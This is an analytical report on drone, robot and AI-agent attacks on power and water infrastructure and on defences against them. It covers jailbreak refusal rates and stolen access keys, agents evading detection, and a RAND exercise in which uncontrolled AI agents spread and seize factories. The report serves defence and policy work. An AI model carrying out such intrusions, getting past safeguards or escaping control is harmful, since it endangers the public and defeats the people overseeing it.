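In November 2024 the FBI arrested Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old from Tennessee, near an electrical substation in Nashville. According to US prosecutors, he planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into it. He had studied earlier attacks and decided that gunfire would not do enough damage. He had ordered the explosives from undercover FBI agents he thought were accomplices. They drove with him to the site, and the FBI arrested him before the drone took off.

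In 2020 a modified drone crashed near a Pennsylvania substation without causing damage. US agencies later described the incident as the first known case in the country in which someone probably used a modified drone to target energy infrastructure.

People with guns have done much more harm. On 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. The utility took four days to restore it to everyone. That is at most 4.3 million customer-hours, more than three times the upper limit for the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid. An 87-year-old woman who depended on oxygen died, and a medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. By late 2025 the police had not announced any arrests.

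Gunfire can damage a substation without causing an outage. In 2013, gunmen caused about $15 million in damage at the Metcalf substation in California, but the utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power. Some plots fail before an attack takes place. In 2023, the FBI arrested two people who had planned to shoot at substations around Baltimore, after one of them discussed the plan with an informant. Courts later sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison.

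A drone can fly over a fence while its operator stays at a distance, and several can arrive at once. For a state attacking another country, these are large advantages over sending agents on foot, who may never get home. They matter less to someone who lives near an unguarded site. That person gains some distance but has to obtain, test and fly a machine that can fail, and a drone that crashes leaves evidence behind.

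States can hire people instead of using robots. Russia recruited "disposable agents" over Telegram to set fires in Poland in 2024, according to VSquare's *Crossing NATO lines*. The police caught most of them, but the organisers were in another country. For a government willing to sacrifice such recruits, an AI-controlled robot would change little unless it was cheaper or more reliable than they are.

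### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses ground robots mainly to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, because drones have made the roads there deadly for drivers. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) also covers supply vehicles adapted for attack and robots that do dangerous engineering work. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and flying drones.

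That attack kept soldiers out of the line of fire, but people still steered the machines. Front-line robots work close to the crews who launch, load and repair them, and an army can accept losing many of the robots. Someone attacking a power station abroad would have neither advantage.

No well-documented attack on a civilian power station, waterworks or port has used a ground robot. Problems with transport, batteries, doors and unreliable handling are probably enough to explain this. Flying drones and people avoid most of these problems.

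### Which jobs AI has taken over

An attack with drones or robots involves at least six kinds of work. The table shows what attackers have needed people to do, and what today's AI would change.

| Stage | Work that people did | What AI changes now | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Bought equipment, rented premises, assembled drones | Helps with research and paperwork | High, because sellers, landlords and informants may report it |
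| Transport | Hired drivers and moved the machines | Little | High on the road, where police or a driver may find them |
| Launch | Chose the moment and gave the order | Little, since remote control already works | High, because anyone nearby can see it |
| Guidance | Planned routes and steered | Helps pilots, and may replace them for part of a flight | Medium, depending on radar and radio monitoring |
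| Assessment | Compared videos and satellite images | Helps sort images, but people still judge the damage | Low from a distance, higher for someone at the site |
| Resupply | Built and delivered more drones | Little | High, because defenders now know what to look for |

AI has made the most difference to guidance, which took the least time in Operation Spiderweb. The pilots trained for months, but their flights were over within hours. Replacing every pilot with software might have shortened the 18 months slightly, but the SBU would still have needed the couple in Chelyabinsk, the warehouse, the trucks and the drivers.

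Better guidance could matter more for a small group. If each drone needs a skilled pilot, the group can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots. Software that let one person supervise ten drones would remove that limit. The group would still have to obtain the drones and bring them near the target. In Nashville, the plan failed because Philippi tried to get his explosives from undercover agents.

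A language model could also make equipment easier to acquire, since it can compare suppliers, translate messages and fill in forms. But the planner would still depend on sellers and drivers. A seller can become suspicious of an order, and a driver who finds drones in his cargo can call the police.

Repeated attacks need resupply, which is easy to overlook because a single attack does not. The day after Spiderweb, Russian police began searching trucks across the country, and people in the Irkutsk region reported traffic jams several kilometres long (Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider's Web*). The searches took up Russian time and money, which helped Ukraine, but they also made the same method much harder to use again. Ukraine could keep attacking refineries because it built the drones at home and launched them from its own territory.

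## Running cyber and robotic operations together at many sites

An attacker who hits several places at once can overwhelm repair crews or clear the way for troops, but many things have to go right at the same time. States have combined hacking with military force at least twice, and probably a third time. Analysts still disagree about how much the hacking achieved. No public record shows AI agents and robots carrying out such an operation together.

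### A power cut on the day of a missile attack

On 10 October 2022, Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, cut the power in a Ukrainian city. Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure the same day, and the city was among the targets. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which found that the hackers had entered the victim's network by June and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months.

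The hackers' method seems to have been ready by about 23 September, more than two weeks before they used it. Proska and colleagues say the hackers may have been waiting for a particular moment, but there is too little evidence to judge whether the outage and the strikes were linked. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the coordination as fact but gives no further evidence.

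Coincidence seems unlikely, because hackers picking a day at random in the month after 23 September would have had about a 1 in 30 chance of picking the first day of the strikes. But the hackers and the missile crews may have received similar orders to attack infrastructure, without anyone matching their timing hour by hour.

The hackers' next step also points to loose coordination. On 12 October they launched a data-destroying program in the victim's office network. It did not touch the SCADA server, although they had been deleting their traces there and the program would have helped them do so. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or teams may have failed to coordinate. If so, one of the world's most experienced groups had trouble coordinating two steps of an attack on a single organisation.

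The outage probably added little to the damage that day. ZeroSecurity's *Latest Ukrainian Power Outage Linked to Sandworm Cyber Group* (2023) counts 84 cruise missiles and 24 drone attacks across 20 cities. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage temporary and says it came before the missiles. Mandiant did not publish how many customers it affected.

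### Viasat, an hour before the invasion

The timing is much clearer in the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to one of its satellites. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

The military value of the attack is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, said in March 2022 that it had caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. In September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the army had mainly used other links, with satellite as a backup.

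The attack spread beyond Ukraine because customers across Europe used the same network. In Germany, the maker of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely, though they kept generating power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Shared equipment let one attack reach many places, but the attackers also hit customers in countries Russia was not invading.

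### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Trump said the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". According to SecurityWeek, the *New York Times* then reported that officials briefed on the raid said cyberattacks had caused power cuts and disabled air-defence radars.

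Gunfire and explosives alone may have cut the power in Caracas. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, records damage to electrical substations in the city. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that at least three were damaged, and that grid and military experts who saw the footage thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. Patrick Miller of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber asked why an attacker who planned to shoot at the substations would also need a cyberattack.

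Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that few areas lost power, and that those areas were without it for a couple of hours. Experts took the length of the outage as a sign of physical damage, because they expected a cyberattack to cause a shorter one. The length is weak evidence, since the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid left some customers without power for up to six hours. The photographs of wrecked equipment are much better evidence of physical damage.

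American officials have since confirmed that hackers took part, but not that they cut the power. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) praises US Cyber Command, which he leads, for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but he does not say what the effects were. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built up the intelligence that let troops find Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Ellis also praised AI for the speed and scale it brings to cyber operations in general, but Matishak does not quote him saying that AI ran any part of the raid.

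Jamming could explain some of the radar trouble. In October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Space Force had used electromagnetic warfare to create a protective "bubble" around the operation, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026). RUSI adds that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years and that its air defences may have been in poor repair, so it is hard to separate the effects of an attack from those of neglect. It argues that the raid's success depended on disabling the air defences, which the Americans could have done with or without a blackout.

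### What the joint operations cost

Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop that finding cyber targets for the one-night Caracas operation had probably taken months, and finding physical ones days. RUSI argues that bombing offers a certainty that cyberattacks cannot easily match, and that hacking is more useful for reconnaissance and for causing confusion at the start of an operation.

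The United States also had to change how its staff worked. Defense One's *US military used new 'non-kinetic' cell to guide cyber ops* (2026) describes a new unit that fits hacking, jamming and similar methods into operational plans. Senator Roger Wicker said planners had included cyber effects from the beginning, according to the Office of Senator Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on U.S. Cyber Command*. AI might shorten the months of research, but someone would still have to fit the hackers' plan to everyone else's.

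### Ten sites at 31 per cent

An attacker's chance of succeeding at many sites at once depends heavily on how much the sites have in common, as a calculation with ten sites shows. In PLCBench, the laboratory test by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents sustained a physical effect in 75 of 240 attempts (about 31 per cent). Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker makes one attempt at each of ten sites and has this chance of success at each.

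| Result | Ten independent sites | Ten sites that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| At least one success | 98% | 31% |
| At least five successes | 17% | 31% |
| All ten succeed | 9 in a million | 31% |

If the sites are independent, the attacker can expect about three successes and will almost certainly get at least one, but has practically no chance of all ten. If all ten sites have the same equipment with the same flaw, a method works either everywhere or nowhere, and the chance of ten successes rises to nearly 31 per cent. The average number of successes is still 3.1, because the chance of complete failure also rises, from 2 per cent to 69 per cent.

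The chance of succeeding at all ten sites also depends heavily on the success rate at each one. GPT 5.5, the best model in PLCBench, achieved 79 per cent, which would give about a 10 per cent chance even if the sites are independent. It would therefore be careless to call a ten-site attack either impossible, on the basis of the nine-in-a-million figure, or easy.

Real sites fall between the two columns. Several of the American water utilities attacked in July 2026 had similar set-ups, but the results of the attacks varied widely. Identical equipment can give an attacker the same access at every site, but what the attacker can do with that access depends on what the equipment is connected to.

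### Counting access, defenders and recovery

PLCBench's agents started with a working connection to the controller, and nobody tried to stop them. A real attacker has to reach the controller, avoid being stopped, and then cause harm that lasts after staff respond. The next table adds an invented probability for each of these steps, assuming the sites are independent.

| What the calculation includes | Chance at one site | Average successes at ten sites | At least one success | All ten succeed |
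|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rate only | 31% | 3.1 | 98% | 9 in a million |
| Reaching the controller (30%) | 9% | 0.9 | 63% | 5 in 100 billion |
| Defenders fail to stop it (50%) | 5% | 0.5 | 38% | 5 in 100 trillion |
| Harm outlasts repair (20%) | 1% | 0.1 | 9% | Practically none |

Shared equipment, such as the same controller, helps an attacker less when staff can intervene, because each utility has its own workers who may notice that something is wrong and switch a pump to manual. Suppose the first two steps succeed or fail together at all ten sites, which gives a 9 per cent chance of controlling the process at every one. If each site's staff respond independently, the chance of lasting harm at all ten is only about 1 in 100 billion.

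Sites sometimes depend on the same people for repairs, though. If ten small utilities rely on one contractor, nine may have to wait while it repairs the first. Attacking them together would then cause longer outages than attacking them one at a time. These longer outages are the most important thing coordination adds, and an estimate that treats every repair as independent would miss them.

None of these figures is a forecast. PLCBench's 31 per cent is an average over the models, controllers and simulated processes that the researchers chose, and other choices would have given a different rate. The 31 per cent could be too high for a plant with a safety system and an operator watching, or too low for newer models.

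PLCBench also did not require agents to act at a set time. An agent could succeed at any point within an hour, so if ten agents had started together and all succeeded, their 30-second effects would probably not all have overlapped. An attacker who needs ten effects at the same time has to prepare at each site, wait, and then hold each effect long enough for all ten to overlap.

### Keeping ten sites in step

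Intrusions take different amounts of time to prepare, so some have to wait for others. Even when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same network repeatedly, AISI's Zero Energy, its median run took about three times as long as its fastest, and real networks differ far more than repeated runs on the same one. An attacker who gets into the first site in a day and the last in two months has to stay hidden in the first for most of that time.

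The attacker's information goes out of date. A utility may change a password, replace a controller or close a connection without knowing that anyone is using it. If each foothold has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing every week, a single foothold has an 85 per cent chance of still working after eight weeks, but the chance that ten footholds all still work is only about 20 per cent. Checking them more often keeps the information current but gives defenders more activity to notice.

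Attackers also struggle to tell what an attack has achieved, because a system can accept a command without any equipment moving. If the attack cuts a site's network connection, they lose the readings that would show whether it worked.

A power cut can disrupt the attacker's own communications. Mobile phone masts usually have backup batteries, but these run down, as they did across much of Spain and Portugal during the April 2025 blackout. The pilots in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases relied on Russian mobile networks, so a long blackout nearby could have cut them off. Satellite links and autonomous guidance reduce this dependence, but they add equipment that can fail.

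An attack on the first site can also alert the others. A single stopped turbine can pass for an accident, as it did at first at the smaller Polish heat plant, but several stopping on the same morning probably can't. This helps defenders only if the victims report what they see and someone compares the reports in time.

Robots make the timing even harder. A network command arrives in a fraction of a second, while a delivery robot moving at 7 kilometres an hour needs almost an hour and a half to cover 10 kilometres. If a locked gate delays it, the cyberattack may be over before the robot arrives. The organisers can place machines near each site beforehand, but then someone may find them, as one of the truck drivers in the air-base operation did.

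### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are already good at doing many separate jobs in parallel. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic described used them this way against dozens of organisations. The agents' work at one organisation did not depend on what was happening at another, so adding a target mainly meant running more agents.

Teams of AI agents do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the one before. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and other institutions compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial task that agents could divide up, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse. Mistakes also spread, especially when no one checked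 the agents' results.

Another study from 2025, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues, identified 14 ways such teams go wrong. Agents ignored information from other agents, failed to share useful information, or stopped before finishing the job. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved cyberattacks, so they are better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how serious they still are.

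The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that hundreds of newer agents can work together without a person telling them to. But they were looking for information, so it made little difference if some of them failed or arrived late. To attack ten utilities at the same moment, the agents would need to agree on whether every site was ready, and hold back if any wasn't. No published test measures whether they can do this against defended networks.

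If the sites only need to share a start time, the agents hardly need to communicate, because each can follow a clock. This is simple and hard to disrupt, but an agent can't adapt when another site fails. To adapt, the agents have to stay in contact, which defenders can detect or cut.

### Robot fleets and drone swarms

Large fleets of robots work well together when one company controls the machines and the surroundings. Amazon says an AI model it introduced in 2025 to coordinate the movement of its warehouse robots cuts their travel time by 10 per cent. The robots follow known routes on smooth floors, and staff can close an area if something goes wrong.

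In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis. A substation fire contributed to the blackout, which affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. The taxis are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

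The cars got through thousands of dark junctions that day, so the driving software mostly worked. The fleet depended on a small staff that could normally keep up because the cars rarely all needed help at once. An attacker whose robots needed occasional human help would also face many simultaneous requests during a blackout, and would probably have fewer people on call.

Most of the coordination in drone light shows, which look like advanced swarms, happens beforehand. In 2024, a show in Shenzhen, China, flew more than 10,000 drones from one computer. Designers work out each drone's path in advance, and the drones fly in open air with a good satellite signal. They do not have to find anything or decide what to do next.

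An attacker's drones can also fail together. At a 2023 show in Melbourne, wind stronger than the drones could handle brought down 427 of the 500, most of them into the water. Using the same model of drone everywhere makes a fleet easier to program but gives every drone the same limits. The calculation for ten identical sites therefore applies to the attacker's equipment too.

Research swarms operate more autonomously. In 2022, a team at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest using only onboard cameras and computers, without satellite positioning. In tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised a swarm of 130 real and 30 simulated machines. Both were large technical achievements, but the teams had prepared the machines beforehand and were there to recover them.

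In the war in Ukraine, the groups have been much smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. The software let the drones decide among themselves when each would strike, but people chose the target area and authorised the attack. This is good evidence that software can save pilots' time in one place, but it doesn't show whether separate groups can coordinate across a country or with a cyberattack.

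### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The closest thing to a published rehearsal of a combined attack is an exercise about the government's response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that the research organisation RAND ran from spring 2025. In each session, 11 to 14 current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to advise the president.

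In the first half, they learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it, and similar attacks were happening around the world. In the second half, a week later, investigators blamed AI agents that no one controlled, which were spreading through computer systems and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

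The participants struggled most with attribution. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to stop it from spreading. They could not easily do both, but some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over and protecting military communications.

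They also wanted to switch off dangerous machines without switching off everything, but did not know which machines were at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own most of the machines, and some of the makers are abroad. One group pointed out that officials would need to coordinate all this over telephone and computer networks that the AI might already control. Participants who discussed the public's role disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect robots, because doing so might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

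The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would find difficult, but not of whether such an attack is possible. Its designers wrote the attack's success into the scenario, so no AI had to break into a network, control a robot or get past a plant's operators. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because the potential harm was so large, but said it was unclear how control might be lost. The four sessions used nearly the same scenario, so their shared conclusion that better preparation is needed doesn't make the attack itself more likely.

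The scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no attack like it has happened. It may also have been too optimistic about the speed of the investigation. Its investigators identified the attacker within a week, while real investigators in Poland needed more than three months to work out what had happened at one small heat plant.

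## Who can obtain the capability, and which defences hold

AI companies offer their strongest cyber models only to approved users, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised, have been matching them within about four to seven months. Cheap, familiar precautions would probably have prevented most of the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, because the attackers relied on controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Many small utilities, however, have nobody to take those precautions.

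### Restricted access to the strongest models

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model with a Critical rating. OpenAI at first planned to limit its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and add approved defenders later. Anthropic has never released its Mythos model to the general public. In October 2026 it launched a programme with three levels of access for security teams that meet its requirements, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). These restrictions also delay defenders' access. Duke Energy and other American power companies spent months asking for the strongest models before Anthropic gave them access in late summer.

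Other users get models that usually refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested this with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each try against Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need eight tries for an even chance of getting one answer. But an intrusion needs many answers. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts more closely and refuses more of their requests.

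Refusals also depend on the version of the model. Booz Allen reports that OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version tuned for security work carried it out. Attackers therefore have a reason to steal approved users' accounts. The activist whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had used other customers' access keys for a month.

AISI switched these safeguards off for its Zero Energy test, so the results don't reflect how the models perform with them on (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A criminal with an ordinary Astra account would probably do much worse.

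### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its refusals with further training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

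In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown again.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the model in July, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier. The best American models averaged 28.5.

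Kimi K3 was further behind at turning software flaws into working attacks, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In 41 tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of this lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. Still, a utility planning its defences for 2028 should probably assume that attackers will have a model about as capable as Astra that does not refuse to help them.

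Price is unlikely to stop anyone. AISI estimates that a long attempt on The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model doesn't get as far.

### What states, criminals and lone attackers would still lack

| | State | Criminal group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Little, since a state can run or develop its own | Reliable access to the best closed models | The same, with less money for computing |
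| Knowledge of the plant | Details of each site, which take time to collect | Industrial engineers | Engineers, and anyone to check the AI's mistakes |
| Drones or robots | Safe routes to distant sites | A supply of machines and skilled operators | Helpers, transport and replacements |
| Reason to hold back | Retaliation, and the value of keeping access for a war | Easier ways to make money | Fear of arrest |

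States gain the least from public models because they already have hackers, engineers and test equipment. AI could still let the same staff prepare attacks on more sites at once. The table's last row matters most for states, since some have kept access to utilities for months without using it.

Criminals have the skills to break into office networks, but little reason to learn how a pumping station works. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that they avoid extra work and can still make money from years-old software flaws. He had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws. The threat from criminals would grow if an AI agent could find the link to the plant as a by-product of an ordinary break-in, as Claude did in Monterrey.

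A lone attacker gains the most from AI relative to what they could do before. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* says that one person with AI agents can do the work of several hackers. That is plausible for an attack through a network, but AI agents help much less with a drone attack, because the attacker still needs the drone, the payload and a way to reach the site.

### Closing the route to the controller

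Taking a controller off the internet removes the easiest way in, and this works equally well against a person and an AI. Joshua Corman told CBS News that the water systems attacked in the summer had no firewalls and, in most cases, no passwords.

Exposed control systems can be secured quickly. In October 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys found about 400 control screens at American water facilities that were reachable online. Censys alerted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the software's maker, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 per cent of the screens were still accessible without a password. The repair was easier because all the facilities used the same software, although shared equipment can also speed up an attack.

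Passwords help stop an attacker from gaining a foothold in a network and from moving on to the control systems. In Monterrey, Claude's list of likely passwords failed. A password of eight random letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible combinations, and an agent making ten guesses a second would need about 4,500 years on average to find the right one. But a password gives little protection if it is still the factory default or if the agent can read it in an employee's email. Older controllers that don't support passwords have to be protected by the network around them.

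Separating the office network from the plant's makes it harder for attackers to move to the control systems, though the evidence for this is mixed. Barriers slowed the AI models in Booz Allen's model factory but did not stop them from reaching their objectives. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers came in through a misconfigured mobile-data network. No public test seems to have compared the same agent's success with and without separation, so nobody knows how large the benefit is.

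Some plants use a stricter barrier called a one-way gateway, whose hardware can send readings out but cannot physically pass anything back. An intruder on the office network can't send commands through it, however capable the AI is. The plant's own staff can't either, which is a drawback for a small utility that saves on labour by running its pumps remotely.

### Limits that only someone on site can change

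Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks changes to the control program unless someone turns the key. In the Triton attack in Saudi Arabia, staff had left the safety controllers' keys in the position that allowed reprogramming, which let the attackers load their malware.

A controller's key switch often blocks changes to the program but still allows new operating values, because operators need to adjust those from the control room. The agents in PLCBench changed stored values, so a key switch might not have stopped them. Fixed upper and lower limits on these values in the program would help more, provided the switch also keeps intruders from altering the limits.

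An independent safety system is meant to prevent lasting damage even after an intruder controls the process. During the Triton attack, the safety system shut down the plant, which protected the workers and equipment but stopped production. An attacker can therefore still cause an outage. None of the AI tests on PLCs has measured how well agents perform against a separate safety system. No network command can switch off simple mechanical protections, such as overflow pipes and pressure-relief valves.

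### Catching an intruder in time

Monitoring can interrupt an attack at any stage, but only if someone or something acts on the alert. In Booz Allen's simulation, human defenders took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while the AI attacker took over the network in six minutes.

Whether human defenders can respond in time depends on the network. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the fastest attack took more than five hours, so a team that responded in 45 minutes would have had plenty of time if it had received an early alert. Strong protection and monitoring therefore work best together, because protection gives defenders time to respond. But Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says that agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

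Automatic responses are faster than human ones but riskier in a plant than in an office. An accountant whose laptop is wrongly disconnected by security software loses an hour, but wrongly disconnecting the computer that runs a treatment works may cause the kind of outage the software is meant to prevent.

### Booz Allen's claim of a 95 per cent reduction

Booz Allen says it can cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 per cent with false passwords, decoy services and misleading files. These are meant to make an AI agent waste time or reveal itself, so that the defence can shut it out automatically. Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* describes the test, in which Booz Allen gave several models and attack programs two hours each and counted how often they took control, compromised the network or stole data.

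The description leaves out the number of attempts and the success rate without the traps. If 80 per cent of attacks succeeded without traps, a 95 per cent reduction would leave a rate of 4 per cent. To show with reasonable confidence that the true rate was no higher, Booz Allen would need to see about 75 attacks fail in a row. The 95 per cent figure also comes from the best arrangement of traps the company tried, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the benefit.

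Because of the two-hour limit, an agent that was only delayed by decoys could fail this test, whereas a real attacker could let it continue. On Zero Energy, every successful run took more than two hours even without decoys. Real attackers would also adapt once they knew that defenders used decoys, for example by having agents check where a password came from before trying it.

Sant-Miller also reports no test in an industrial plant, and Booz Allen uses the 95 per cent figure to advertise a product in *Vellox Labs Guile*. The figure should not be applied to a water utility.

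Decoys are still a promising defence. At the large Polish heat plant, security software stopped a destructive program after the program altered decoy files. A decoy controller could work similarly. Staff have no reason to contact it, so any attempt to do so is suspicious. A small utility could set one up without an AI product, though it would need someone to receive the alert.

### Running by hand and replacing what breaks

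Rehearsed manual operation and spare parts limit how long the harm lasts, even if nobody detects the attack early or understands how it happened. Manual operation kept water flowing in many American towns in July 2026, and it has the longest record of success of any defence here. Its weakness is staffing, so a useful drill would test how many sites the available workers can run and for how many days.

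Spare controllers are useful only with a recent, tested copy of the control program. Staff at the smaller Polish plant had backups and restarted the same day. A utility without backups would have to reconstruct settings that may exist only in a former contractor's files. Spares for the largest equipment are expensive, but waiting for a replacement is worse, since new high-voltage transformers often take two years or more to arrive. An attack that destroyed several would cause disruption lasting longer than any drill prepares for.

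### Who may stop a drone

Defenders have to detect a drone before they can stop it. Small drones can look like birds on radar. Radio sensors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, but miss drones that fly without a radio link. Cameras and microphones have a short range and work less well in bad weather or noise. A site that needs reliable warning therefore has to combine several kinds of sensor, which few water utilities could afford.

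A utility that detects a drone may have no legal right to stop it. American law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and private jamming is illegal because it can disrupt aircraft and emergency radios. For years, only the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security could disable drones, and only in certain circumstances. In December 2025 Congress extended the power to trained state and local police, but not to utilities' guards. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let federal police shoot drones down, shortly after drone sightings closed Munich airport.

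These limits are sensible because a drone that falls on a road can kill someone, and guards may mistake a lost hobby drone for an attack. But a drone crosses a fence in seconds and the police may be half an hour away, so for most civilian sites, protecting the equipment is more practical than stopping the drone. Ukraine has surrounded transformers with sandbags, wire cages and concrete, which can stop small drones and fragments but not a direct hit from a large missile. It may be easiest to stop an attack before the drone takes off, as the FBI did in Nashville.

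### Why small utilities lack the basics

About 90 per cent of American water utilities serve fewer than 3,300 people, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who do several jobs and depend on contractors. Only 1 per cent of community water systems belong to the industry's body for sharing warnings, partly because of its fees.

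Small utilities are the easiest targets, but they serve only a small minority of Americans, so outages there affect the fewest people. However, Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, points out that some rural utilities supply cooling water to data centres, and disrupting one could have effects far beyond the town.

Even well-staffed operators have trouble with security updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reports. But Hitachi (2026), which makes control systems, says that operators of essential services often can't interrupt those services to install updates, and that AI is shortening the time before attackers exploit a newly published flaw. If nobody can update or monitor a piece of equipment, the centre advises taking it offline.

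In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 broke basic legal requirements on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some used default passwords or let former employees log in. The figure doesn't measure how many systems a hacker could enter, because a missing document counts as a violation and the inspected systems may not be typical. It probably doesn't cover the smallest utilities, since the law requires these assessments only from systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

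In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from water-industry groups, and the agency withdrew the requirement. The industry now wants its own body to write the rules, while a bill in Congress would have the EPA set standards. The industry's proposal would mainly apply to utilities that serve at least 3,300 people.

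Duties to report attacks are weak too. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours once CISA issues a detailed rule, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. Its draft would have exempted most small water systems. With no duty in force, the early counts of the July attacks were unreliable. The FBI had reports from 27 providers on 30 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026), while Minnesota alone listed more than 30 affected systems.

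### The assistance programmes of 2026

Four programmes launched between August and October offer utilities free help.

| Programme | Who runs it | What it offers | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center, 7 August | National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project | Warnings and information about vulnerabilities | Small utilities |
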